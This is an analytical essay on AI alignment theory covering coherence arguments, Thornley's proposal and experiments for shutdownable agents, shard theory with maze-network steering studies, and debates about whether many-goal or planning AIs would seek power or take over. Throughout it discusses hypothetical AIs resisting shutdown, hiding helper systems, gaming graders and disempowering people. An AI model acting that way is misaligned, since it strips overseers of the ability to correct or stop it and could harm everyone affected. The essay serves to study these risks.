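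Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face and where someone is likely to exploit them. An AI that trades metals all day would probably lose its circular preferences about metals, but its preferences about being switched off come up far less often, and no dealer profits if they are inconsistent.

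### A shutdown proposal that uses incomplete preferences

If coherence arguments were sound, developers could not rely on incomplete preferences to make an AI safe, because a capable AI would make its preferences complete. If the arguments fail, incomplete preferences might solve the off-switch problem that MIRI gave up on in 2015. According to Thornley, the theorems that make this problem look so hard all assume complete preferences.

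In the 2015 model, the agent had no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown only if it valued shutdown exactly as much as continuing to run, so any change in its prospects could create an incentive. Such a change would not create a preference in an AI with a preferential gap between a short life, in which people switch it off early, and a long one. For example, if the AI wanted paperclips and the long life offered one more of them, it would still have no preference between the two.

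Thornley's main principle is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start until somebody shuts it down. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes. Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case an AI turns out to have bad aims and no particular dislike of resisting shutdown, so it should work even on an AI that cares only about paperclips.

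#### Resisting or allowing shutdown

A real AI can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, so Thornley has to extend the principle to gambles. In one of his examples, people want to switch off an AI that makes paperclips. Resisting would use up one paperclip's worth of effort but would make early shutdown much less likely.

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
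| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. An AI that follows POST compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it is shut down early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is shut down late, so it allows shutdown.

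This result also requires that an agent with no preference between several outcomes not give up anything to make one of them more likely. Thornley gives the example of a customer who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's wheel and so has no reason to bribe the server to rig the spin. Together with POST, this condition implies that the agent never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to run, which Thornley calls Neutrality. His proof covers cases in which the agent would have to give up something, however small, to resist shutdown.

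Under some further conditions, the agent acts like a maximizer that is certain it cannot affect its chances of being shut down. It adds up how well an action does at each length of life and ignores how likely each length is. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

This also helps with Wentworth's objection. The gaps in the AI's preferences are between lives of definitely different lengths. A competent AI would seldom face such a choice, because almost every action available to it leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Thornley says its preferences among its actual options would be complete, so it would have few gaps to fill, though it would still rank those options in an unusual way.

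In a discussion of the later experiments, one of the researchers accepted that POST does not stop an AI from building other AI systems that might resist shutdown, if building them looked worthwhile no matter how long the AI itself lived. But the AI would not give up anything extra to hide these systems in order to live longer, which should make them easier for people to notice.

#### Training agents to have gaps

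Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a way of training these preferences into simple programs that collect coins on a grid. Each program plays the same grid many times and gets less reward for repeating a lifespan it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lifespans, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

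Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the same method on neural networks. In one grid, the program can reach a coin worth 2 before it is shut down, or press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. Its reward for a coin is

0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, *i* is the number of the current game, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. Suppose it has played ten games and chosen the short life every time. In the eleventh game, the first part of the formula is 0.59 if it chooses the short life again and 1.69 if it chooses the long one. Because of the division by *m*, the coin worth 4 earns no more in a long life than the coin worth 2 does in a short one.

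The trained programs chose fairly randomly between short and long lives, even on grids that weren't used in training. On those new grids, they were also 11% or 18% better, depending on the training algorithm, than ordinary programs at collecting the coins available in the length of life they chose. The ordinary programs did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the other programs from memorizing those grids.

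The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks with a short and a long version. Training lowered the probability Qwen gave the long version from 99.5% to 48.7%. The trained model also almost always avoided the worse way of doing each version.

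The more important test used a kind of question that the models had not seen in training. They could accept a lower score for each possible length of life, as in the paperclip example, in exchange for a higher chance of being shut down later. This trade always raised the expected score. The average probability of accepting it fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, accepting was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions for both models, but after training this was true of only about 1% of the questions for Qwen and none for Llama.

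The training carried over to a new kind of choice, as Thornley's theory predicted. But an agent that fully satisfied Neutrality would never give something up to influence when it is shut down, and these models still did so fairly often. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score no matter how long it ran, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid any option that involved delaying shutdown. The models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and the experiments did not test the method on AI agents that do real work on a computer.

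#### What it costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI trained in this way gives up too much. Staying on longer is often right, because the AI can use the time to do more good. The program on the grid would press the button only half the time even if pressing it gave the program time to collect a thousand more coins. Thorstad compares its reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you are jailed, you will be better off having kept the money. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

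Thornley had discussed a similar case, in which a man offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing to pay is a mistake if you would rather lose $10 than have your windshield smashed. But an AI that follows POST doesn't prefer a long life with 2 paperclips to a short life with 1, so by its own standards it loses nothing when it allows shutdown. This answers the objection that the AI reasons badly, but its users may still lose something, since they may well prefer it to stay on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of usefulness takes the length of the AI's life as given, and leaves the broader question to future experiments.

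Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. Thornley's own shutdown theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would like to eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares at all about people's wishes might similarly prefer to keep working but stop when someone asks. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a prediction about all capable AI systems, but a weaker objection to Thornley's proposal, which he designed for an AI that has failed to develop regard for people's wishes. Developers would have to accept the proposal's loss of performance whether or not the AI turned out to need it.

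### What the theorems license

If a developer knows that an AI cares about certain outcomes and that it can rank all of them, the developer may use the theorems to predict that the AI will weigh those outcomes consistently when somebody could profit from its mistakes. The developer cannot use the theorems to learn which outcomes the AI cares about, or whether it also cares about how it brings them about. Even if it is perfectly coherent, the machine that calculates digits of pi could want nothing but digits, which would give it a strong reason to disable its off switch, or it could want its operators' consent more than any number of digits and so leave the switch alone.

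The strong versions of the replies about off switches and limited tasks hold only for the first kind of machine, and money pump arguments give no reason to expect that kind rather than the second. The experiments on small language models also show that developers can deliberately train at least some gaps into an AI's preferences. Whether an AI would keep such gaps, or the wish for consent, when it could earn more without them depends on how people train it and what it competes against.

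## What does shard theory put in place of the maximizer, and would it last?

Coherence theorems don't determine what an AI will care about. Shard theory tries to explain this by looking at how training works. Pope and Turner presented it in a series of posts in 2022, mainly as an account of how people come to have values, and drew conclusions about AI systems that learn from reward.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, published a short summary called *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). It describes human values as shards, which are influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular situations activate. When someone sees a friend smile, for instance, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many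 such episodes, the person has a friendship shard.

### How shards steer an agent

Turner has also used the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Suppose that it is a robot, and that it gets a reward whenever it looks after a dog or finishes cutting a diamond. As with the robot that put trash in a bin, each reward strengthens whatever led up to it. After thousands of rewards the network might contain rules like these:

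- if a dog is in view, go to it
- if someone mentions a dog and no work is waiting, plan a visit
- if there is a rough diamond on the bench, pick up the cutting tool

The dog shard consists of the first two rules and many others like them. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) imagines a similar shard for candy, made up of a few thousand rules. Some of these rules trigger an action directly, while others set a goal for the agent's general ability to plan. An agent made of shards can therefore plan. For example, once the robot has decided to visit a dog, it can look up the bus timetable.

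Shard theorists often say that shards "bid" for actions and plans, meaning that they raise or lower the chance that the agent will choose them. In a simple version, each active shard adds points to the agent's options, and the chance of choosing an option with *a* points over one with *b* points is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). For example, when the robot is at its bench, the diamond shard might give 2 points to continuing its work.

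- A dog barks in the next room, and the dog shard gives 1 point to going to see it. The robot goes with a probability of 27%.
- The dog walks into the workshop, and the dog shard gives 3 points to attending to it. The robot stops work with a probability of 73%.

The dog is the same and needs the same care in both cases. An expected-utility maximizer would work out what each option achieved for dogs and for diamonds, and weigh the two at a fixed exchange rate. It would make the same choice both times unless it learned something new from seeing the dog, such as that the dog was hurt or quicker to reach.

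Turner called the idea of maximizing a shard "a type error". A shard takes in a situation and produces a tendency to act. It need not contain a ranking of possible futures, so there may be no quantity to maximize. A shard also doesn't need to be exactly right. If an engineer deleted the rule about people mentioning dogs, the robot would visit dogs less often but would still care about them.

Under the theory, an agent can also manage its own shards. Turner's example is a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse. The robot could likewise ask for a workshop further from the kennels.

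This picture of a person is plausible but loose. Nobody has defined a shard precisely enough for a researcher to count the shards in a network. Without such a definition, people can easily describe almost any inconsistent behaviour as a contest between shards after the fact, so the theory needs to make predictions in advance.

### Why a value need not be perfect

A common warning in the classic replies is that an AI will exploit any flaw in the goal its makers give it. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, traced this worry to one plan for building safe AI, in which developers find an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and make sure the AI cares only about that objective.

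For example, developers who want diamonds might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds an expert would expect from a plan, then train an AI to find the plans with the highest grades. If they succeed, the AI aims for high grades, so it ranks a plan that tricks the expert into expecting a trillion diamonds above one that produces a thousand real ones.

The danger grows with the number of plans the AI compares. Someone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one they have overestimated, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose one plan in a million fools the grader into giving it the top grade. An AI that thinks of five plans at random and takes the best has a 1 in 200,000 chance of taking such a plan. If it compares a million random plans, the chance is 63%, and if it compares all possible plans, it is certain to take one. Turner was 95% confident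 that any such grader would have flaws of this kind, because there are so many possible plans and real tasks have no precise definition of success.

The robot also evaluates plans, but a high evaluation isn't its goal. Turner compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to deceive her. The other cares about working hard, so he has no reason to choose a plan that merely looks like hard work. A robot that values diamonds is like the second child. If it expects a line of thought to lead to a plan that looks brilliant but produces no diamonds, it has a reason to avoid that line of thought.

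Turner sketched how such an agent might plan. It starts with no plan and thinks of five possible changes. It adopts one that it expects to lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't think of an improvement. Critics objected that a short list of candidates is not safe in itself, because safety depends on where the candidates come from. If the process that suggests plans has become very good at suggesting ones the agent will like, five may be enough to include a bad one.

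Turner answered that the agent can think about its own thinking and will avoid planning methods that it expects to mislead it. This works only when the agent foresees the problem. People who know that hunger affects their shopping can write a list before they leave home, but nobody anticipates every such trap.

Soares illustrated the classic worry with faces. Grace's essay had argued that AI can learn human concepts quite accurately, and Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image an AI rated as most face-like looked human. An image generator normally produces typical faces, which do look human, but the image that gets the highest possible score from a face detector may not look human at all. Turner replied that agents don't use their concepts this way. For example, people who want friends don't look for whatever would most strongly excite the friend-detecting parts of their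 brains.

Both could be right, because they were describing different kinds of search. The classic warning applies to any system that searches very widely for the highest score on some internal measure. Turner showed that planning need not work like that, which refutes the claim that every planner needs a flawless goal to be safe.

#### Does this make alignment easier?

Researchers have not found an objective that would be safe to maximize, even for a task like making diamonds or copying a strawberry. Turner thought this showed only that looking for such an objective is a bad method, not that alignment is extremely hard. He saw a reward or training score as a tool for shaping a network, which doesn't have to match the goal the network should learn. For the diamond task, he proposed taking a network that has already learned a lot about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

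He added that people, the only known minds with human-compatible values, did not acquire those values by adopting a perfect objective. The human example shows that a perfect objective is unnecessary. It gives developers less help in choosing rewards, since evolution built the human reward system and nobody knows how to reproduce its effects in a network.

Several readers objected that Turner had asked how anyone could build a perfect grader without explaining how to put the right value into the AI, which might be just as hard. Turner replied by comparing what developers would have if each approach succeeded. An AI that really cares about diamonds makes diamonds, but one that really cares about grades might not, even if its grader really tries to measure diamonds. That is a good reason to prefer his approach, but it doesn't show how likely the approach is to succeed.

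The argument also covers only self-deception. A robot that cares about diamonds has no reason to fool itself, but a plan it regards as ingenious might still horrify the people who built it. Turner considered this objection and answered that two agents can differ harmlessly, as when a parent likes latte and a child likes mocha. But he accepted that an AI that wants paperclips will systematically come up with plans that are bad for people who want love. The trouble then comes from the AI's values, however sensibly it plans.

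### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

In early 2023, Turner and several collaborators tested shard theory on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes an image of the whole maze as input at every step, and has no memory of previous steps. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead.

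The interesting mazes have a fork, where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. An agent that maximizes reward, and prefers to get it sooner, should care how many steps away the cheese is but not how far away it is in a straight line, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Shard theory suggested that cheese would attract the mouse more strongly when it looked close, even if the path to it was just as long. Turner proposed this test before the project began.

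Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and checked it on another 2,000. The model used four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and it was right 83.3% of the time. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been right 69.1% of the time. Of the two distances in Turner's prediction, the number of steps to the cheese had the larger effect, with a coefficient of −1.08, but straight-line distance had a separate effect of −0.62.

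The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered more than either. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the top right, while in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. This fits the idea that situations resembling those in training activate a shard more strongly. However, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork itself was further from the corner, which the researchers had not expected and said they did not understand.

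*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a research paper with the same title, followed later that year. Its predictions, based on about 5,000 mazes and three of the distances, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would go to the cheese. The findings were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

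So shard theory made a risky prediction that came true. A utility function could still fit the mouse's behaviour by making cheese worth less when it looks far away, but that function would be clumsy and nobody would have proposed it beforehand. The network's design might also explain part of the effect. Most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, so distant cheese may have less influence on what the network calculates at the fork.

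#### Steering the mouse from inside

The researchers also looked for the cheese shard inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese, with high values at its location.

To check this, Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. They then set a single number in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places towards the top right. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the eleven channels can't be the only part of the network that responds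 to cheese.

In another test, Turner and colleagues recorded the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference from the network's numbers as the mouse moved. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time. Random changes of about the same size made it behave erratically instead.

One reader asked whether the researchers had found a motive or only a belief about where the cheese was. Moving a restaurant's pin on a map can send a hungry driver to the wrong street without changing what the driver wants. Turner replied that any motive must ultimately consist of parts that don't look like motives, and that a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is counts as part of one. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence for shards in particular, because a maximizer would also need to represent where the cheese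 is.

The experiments do count against the simple view that the network has one goal, which it learned wrongly. The researchers first expected to find two goals, cheese and corner, but later decided that even this was too simple. In later tests on the same network in an empty maze, cheese strongly affected the mouse's direction when nearby but had very little effect when far away, although every tested layer of the network carried information about whether cheese was present.

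#### What more mazes added

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later ran a larger study of how training history shapes what an agent pursues. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Twelve were trained to pursue a single object, and the other 96 were trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, testing all 276 pairs from a set of 24, some of which had colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

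Agents kept some of their attraction to the first object's features after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more strongly and paid less attention to whatever was new about the second object. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. This is roughly what shard theory predicts. If developers trained the robot with dogs first and diamonds later, it would probably still care about dogs.

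But the same agents were also surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores, by the same formula as in the example of the robot at its bench. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Brown and Young call such preferences coherent, which is a weaker condition than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because it allows choices to vary by chance and does not cover gambles.

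An agent can acquire its values piecemeal and still choose much as if it had a single scale of value. The result is consistent with the one about the mouse, because the researchers ran 100 trials with each pair of objects, which would have averaged out much of the effect of distance. A robot that usually prefers diamonds to dogs would get a higher score for diamonds even if it stopped what it was doing to attend to any dog that came into view.

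These networks are all small, and none can think about its own preferences or change them. The experiments offer some support for shard theory's account of how values form, but they can't show what a more capable agent would do with its shards once it noticed them.

### Would an agent keep its shards?

The main objection to taking comfort in shard theory is that shards might not last. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change how it makes decisions. A robot that loses work time whenever it thinks of dogs might well choose to make such a change.

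Wei Dai raised this with Turner in an online exchange in 2024. Turner had agreed that people will eventually have AI systems that act on their own to achieve certain tasks, but not that these systems will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. He thought that studying that structure was probably a waste of time. Dai gave several reasons to study it anyway. One was that something like a goal-directed optimizer is the only kind of mind we know of that looks anywhere close to reflectively stable, though he did not rule out that people might discover another.

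Dai then asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, either because its shards reached a compromise or because one took over.

#### What Turner granted

Turner accepted that a wide range of such agents would end up that way, and used the dogs and diamonds to explain why. Suppose the robot cuts three diamonds an hour, but would cut four if it didn't keep stopping to daydream about dogs. In an eight-hour day it cuts 24 diamonds. Without the daydreams, it could cut 24 in six hours and spend the other two hours with real dogs, so it has a reason to stop daydreaming whether it cares more about diamonds or dogs. If it can change itself, it will tend to remove conflicts like this.

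He nevertheless called this "a somewhat mild statement". The robot would choose its own utility function by judging the candidates against what it already cares about. Maximizing one candidate might mean filling half the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs and the other half with tiny objects that barely count as diamonds. If the robot foresaw this, it would pick a different function, because its present values give it no reason to want such a future.

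For Turner, then, a utility function is closer to a rule of thumb that an agent draws up to avoid working against itself. He also expected the agent to put most of its effort into becoming consistent in situations it is likely to meet, because working out a perfect policy for bizarre ones would take a lot of computing power and gain it few dogs or diamonds.

#### What Dai answered

Dai agreed that an agent would avoid a utility function with foreseeably terrible results, but pointed out that shards are not necessarily very clever and might pick a bad one by mistake. Suppose the robot settles on one point for every living dog and one for every diamond. As long as it has three dogs and a workbench, the highest-scoring plan is what it would have done anyway. Years later the robot owns a thousand factories, and the highest-scoring plan is to breed dogs in stacked cages. Its old habit of comforting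 unhappy dogs would have counted against the cages, but the robot no longer makes decisions that way.

A mistake like this is disastrous only if the robot can't undo it. If the robot treats the function as a rule of thumb, it can look at the cages, decide they aren't what it had in mind, and revise the function. But then it isn't maximizing one fixed utility function, and its old and new ways of deciding can still conflict. Dai saw an explicit function as the best way to guarantee that they never would, even in unforeseen situations. It would also make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. An agent that wants no more conflicts would therefore want the function to be permanent, but that permanence would make a badly chosen function very dangerous.

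Dai's other objection was that a utility function could be fine for the AI but not for people. If the robot cares only about dogs and diamonds, it may choose a function that represents its values perfectly and then flood an inhabited valley to get at the diamonds underneath. Even if it also had a shard for human welfare, that shard might be weaker than the corresponding one in people, or respond to different things. Turner's argument that agents stay faithful to their existing values doesn't answer this objection, since it applies to bad values as much as to good ones.

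Dai added that rivals might force an AI to become more of an optimizer before it was ready. But the two objections about how the function is chosen would apply even without rivals.

#### Do people outgrow their shards?

A commenter on Turner's essay about nonrobust values made a stronger version of the objection. Suppose the hardworking child moves to a tropical island, where he has to study alone from recorded lectures while his grandmother bakes cakes. His classroom habits are of little use there. If he is capable, he will work out that those habits served the goal of working hard, adopt that goal explicitly, and make a new plan. The commenter expected a superintelligent AI to do this with all its shards and then combine the results into one utility function. The outcome might be hard to recognise, as when a kind person with ordinary scruples turns into a utilitarian willing to do terrible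 things for the greater good.

Another reader replied that the child's existing shards must have led him to adopt the goal and would keep influencing how he pursued it. The reader also doubted that many children who start out with values like "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon them when they grow up and study philosophy. Even people who call themselves utilitarians seem to make most of their decisions in the usual way.

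The evidence from people is mixed. Dai reported already being partly a goal-directed optimizer, and wanting to hand that kind of thinking over to a superintelligence one day because a human brain is slow and unreliable. Another participant said that, if able, they would make themselves better at a few large goals and discard the rest, including the desires for good food and revenge. Few people have done anything so drastic, but nobody has been able to edit their own brain. An AI might have that ability, so the stability of human character is only a rough guide to whether its values would last.

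### Who has to show what?

Turner's concession limits how critics of the classic replies can use shard theory. If they expect shards to settle into a utility function, they cannot answer a warning about a highly capable, self-modifying AI simply by saying that training produces shards. They also have to argue about which function the AI would choose. They can still use the simpler answer for AI systems that have not yet changed themselves much.

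Reflective stability, like the coherence arguments, gives a reason to expect some utility function but doesn't determine what that function contains. In the classic stories about paperclips and digits of pi, the machine starts with a crude goal that someone gave it. Turner's robot writes its own utility function after a long period of caring about particular things, and it tries to preserve them. To show that this would end in disaster, the defenders have to argue that the robot will make a serious and irreversible mistake in summing up its values, or that those values were already bad for people. Dai gave reasons to take both possibilities seriously but did not try to show that either was likely.

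The AI has as much reason as anyone to avoid a dangerous mistake. It could test a new utility function on imagined cases, change itself in small steps, or leave some conflicts unresolved. But this caution doesn't protect people if the AI's values are themselves dangerous. In that case, people's safety depends on what its training rewarded. Turner's proposal to reward the behaviour that developers want is a sensible start, but rewarding the maze network for reaching cheese also taught it to head for the corner.

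## Is an AI with many values, or one that only plans, as dangerous as a single-goal maximizer?

Turner's robot has two values, and a real AI would probably have many more. Defenders of the classic replies often answer that this makes no difference, because the machine that wants only paperclips was a teaching device. Some say the number of goals is irrelevant, and others say an AI becomes dangerous once it plans well enough, whether or not it maximizes anything.

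The history of the example gives them some support. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *paperclip maximizer*, its inventors picked paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because people have few strong feelings about paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many readers took the lesson to be that people might give an AI the wrong instruction, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people might give an AI one goal and it might end up with another that looks completely arbitrary to them. So the paperclips were only an illustration, though it is harder to say whether the maximizing was too.

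### Does the number of goals matter?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world. Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. He thought an AI "country" of this kind would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

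Amodei rejected the argument that an AI would inevitably choose to seek power. As he describes the argument, developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so in the real world. Amodei thought this hid several assumptions, including that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

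He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found something much messier. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and later training seems to select among these characters more than it gives the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from its goals alone.

MIRI called the charge a common misconception and published an answer by Yudkowsky, which the newsletter writer Zvi reprinted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, leads to exactly the same results as one that wants only paperclips. A single goal is easier to explain because the AI's score is then just the expected number of paperclips, whereas with a hundred goals it is a sum of a hundred terms that level off at different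 rates.

#### Paperclips and staples

A small calculation shows what follows if the terms do level off at different rates. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and staples and has 1,000 units of material to divide between them. If it spends *p* units on paperclips and *s* on staples, the result is worth

10(1 − e^(−*p*/10)) + ln(1 + *s*)

The first part levels off quickly. No number of paperclips can be worth more than 10, and 23 units of material are enough to reach 90% of that. The second part grows more and more slowly but never stops growing.

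The AI does best when the last unit it spends on each product adds the same amount. At the margin, paperclips add e^(−*p*/10) per unit and staples add 1/(1 + *s*). Setting these equal gives *p* = 10 × ln(1 + *s*), which leads to these figures:

| Units to divide | Paperclips | Staples | How fully the AI satisfies its want for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 932 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 999,862 | 99.9999% |

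With a thousand times as much material, the AI only doubles the amount it uses for paperclips. Nearly all the material goes to whichever want is slowest to level off, as Yudkowsky's answer suggests. Adding more wants changes little for people who need the material to live. If the AI had 99 wants that each levelled off like the one for paperclips, together they would take about 1.4% of the million units, and staples would get the rest.

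One commenter used the same reasoning to defend Amodei, arguing that if an AI with a hundred wants turns almost everything into staples, "monomaniacally focused" describes its behaviour quite well. On this view, Amodei's mistake was to call the assumption hidden, when the people he criticized had argued for it openly.

In the last column of the table, however, the AI spends almost nothing on paperclips and still gets nearly all the paperclip value there is. Suppose that its second want is for people to do well instead of for paperclips, and that it cares about this only a hundredth as much. If it spends *h* units on people, they add 0.1(1 − e^(−*h*/10)) to its score. With 1,000 units, it would spend 23 on people and satisfy 90% of this want. With a million, it would spend 92 and satisfy 99.99%. The richer AI treats people better because one more staple adds so little to its score. An AI that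 cared even slightly about people might therefore spare them, and the number of its wants would matter after all, since each one is another chance for people to be included.

#### Would people be among its wants?

Yudkowsky argued that an AI with many wants would be no safer than an AI with one. He said his argument relies only on none of the AI's wants being for a universe full of happy beings who care about each other. He put the chance of finding that want among a hundred at practically zero, the same as for one, and compared it to monkeys at typewriters, for whom a hundred attempts at Shakespeare are as hopeless as one.

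This holds only if the chance for each want is extremely small. A hundred independent wants raise a one-in-a-billion chance to one in ten million, but they raise a one-in-a-hundred chance to 63%. Amodei's evidence bears on the chance for each want, because a model that picks up its motives from human writing is not drawing them at random. Yudkowsky expected that objection. He said that monkeys typing letters in the patterns of English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but would still never do it.

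Nobody knows the true number, and the comparison with Shakespeare assumes that the AI's values have to match human values exactly. A good future might require an exact match, but human survival seems to require less, perhaps only that the AI puts some weight on the people who already exist. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to doubt that an AI would create a future people would choose than as a reason to think it would kill everyone.

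There are better reasons to doubt that a slight concern would save people. The AI might satisfy it in ways people wouldn't want, such as by keeping a few hundred humans on a reserve or running simple programs that barely count as people. The calculation also depends on each additional staple being worth less than the last. If every staple were worth 0.05 regardless of the number, the AI would devote no resources to people, because the first unit devoted to them adds only 0.01. And besides occupying material the AI could use, people might build a rival AI or try to switch this one off. An AI that wished people well could still take away their power to interfere, at least until it felt secure.

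### Is planning enough?

Yudkowsky's answer allows the AI to have many goals but still assumes it is a maximizer. His AI with a hundred wants has a utility function and takes whatever action scores highest on it, and the calculation about staples made the same assumption. Amodei had also objected to the idea that an AI pursues its goals in a clean, consequentialist way, and giving the AI more goals doesn't address that objection.

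Zvi wrote that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to someone who isn't yet sure what they want. He wrote that this doesn't require consequentialism, because an AI guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, although it might do so within its rules. That qualification weakens his argument considerably, because an AI that seeks power only within its rules may not be dangerous. A charity that follows the law also tries to raise more money, and few people fear it. Zvi's stronger claim was that an advanced AI would "get over" its psychological complexity and in effect act optimally. This predicts that the AI will become something like a maximizer, as Byrnes also argued in 2026, and supporting it requires showing that training and competition would have that effect.

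#### The plan or the planner

Yudkowsky had argued that the danger comes from planning itself in online conversations with Ngo in September 2021, which Soares moderated. In the logs they published, Ngo suggested that AI systems could come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining much less agentic. For example, an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about the outside world.

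Yudkowsky said his view of intelligence didn't rule out that a system that had memorized a great many shallow patterns might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach. He expected science to be different, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and search for experiments that would distinguish between them, and that search is already a kind of planning. He also thought that general skills carry over. For example, nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it never needs to.

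Ngo then asked about a system that, like Karnofsky's tool, only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked in reply how the system chooses which plans to show. If it designs a strand of DNA, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the design straight to a laboratory and having a person retype it into an email. He had long asked people to picture the paperclip maximizer as a broken time machine, much like the Outcome Pump, that produces whatever output will lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, any strong enough search can discover that fact. For understanding why alignment is difficult, he said, "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search".

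Others found this persuasive. A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post from January 2022, says that the problem lies in how hard the search is, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. Shah (2022), summarizing the conversations in a newsletter, wrote that an AI that changes the world has to produce plans that change the world. The simplest way to get such plans, and so the one he expected people to build first, is to predict consequences and look for ways around obstacles.

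Ngo suggested a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Given a description of one and a goal, it returns a plan that would achieve the goal there. It doesn't try to bring anything about in its actual situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that the system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. Training might not produce a planner whose goals were limited to imaginary situations. A plan that would harm its readers in the imaginary situation might also harm its real readers. And someone could make the planner dangerous, without changing anything inside it, by giving it a description of the real world.

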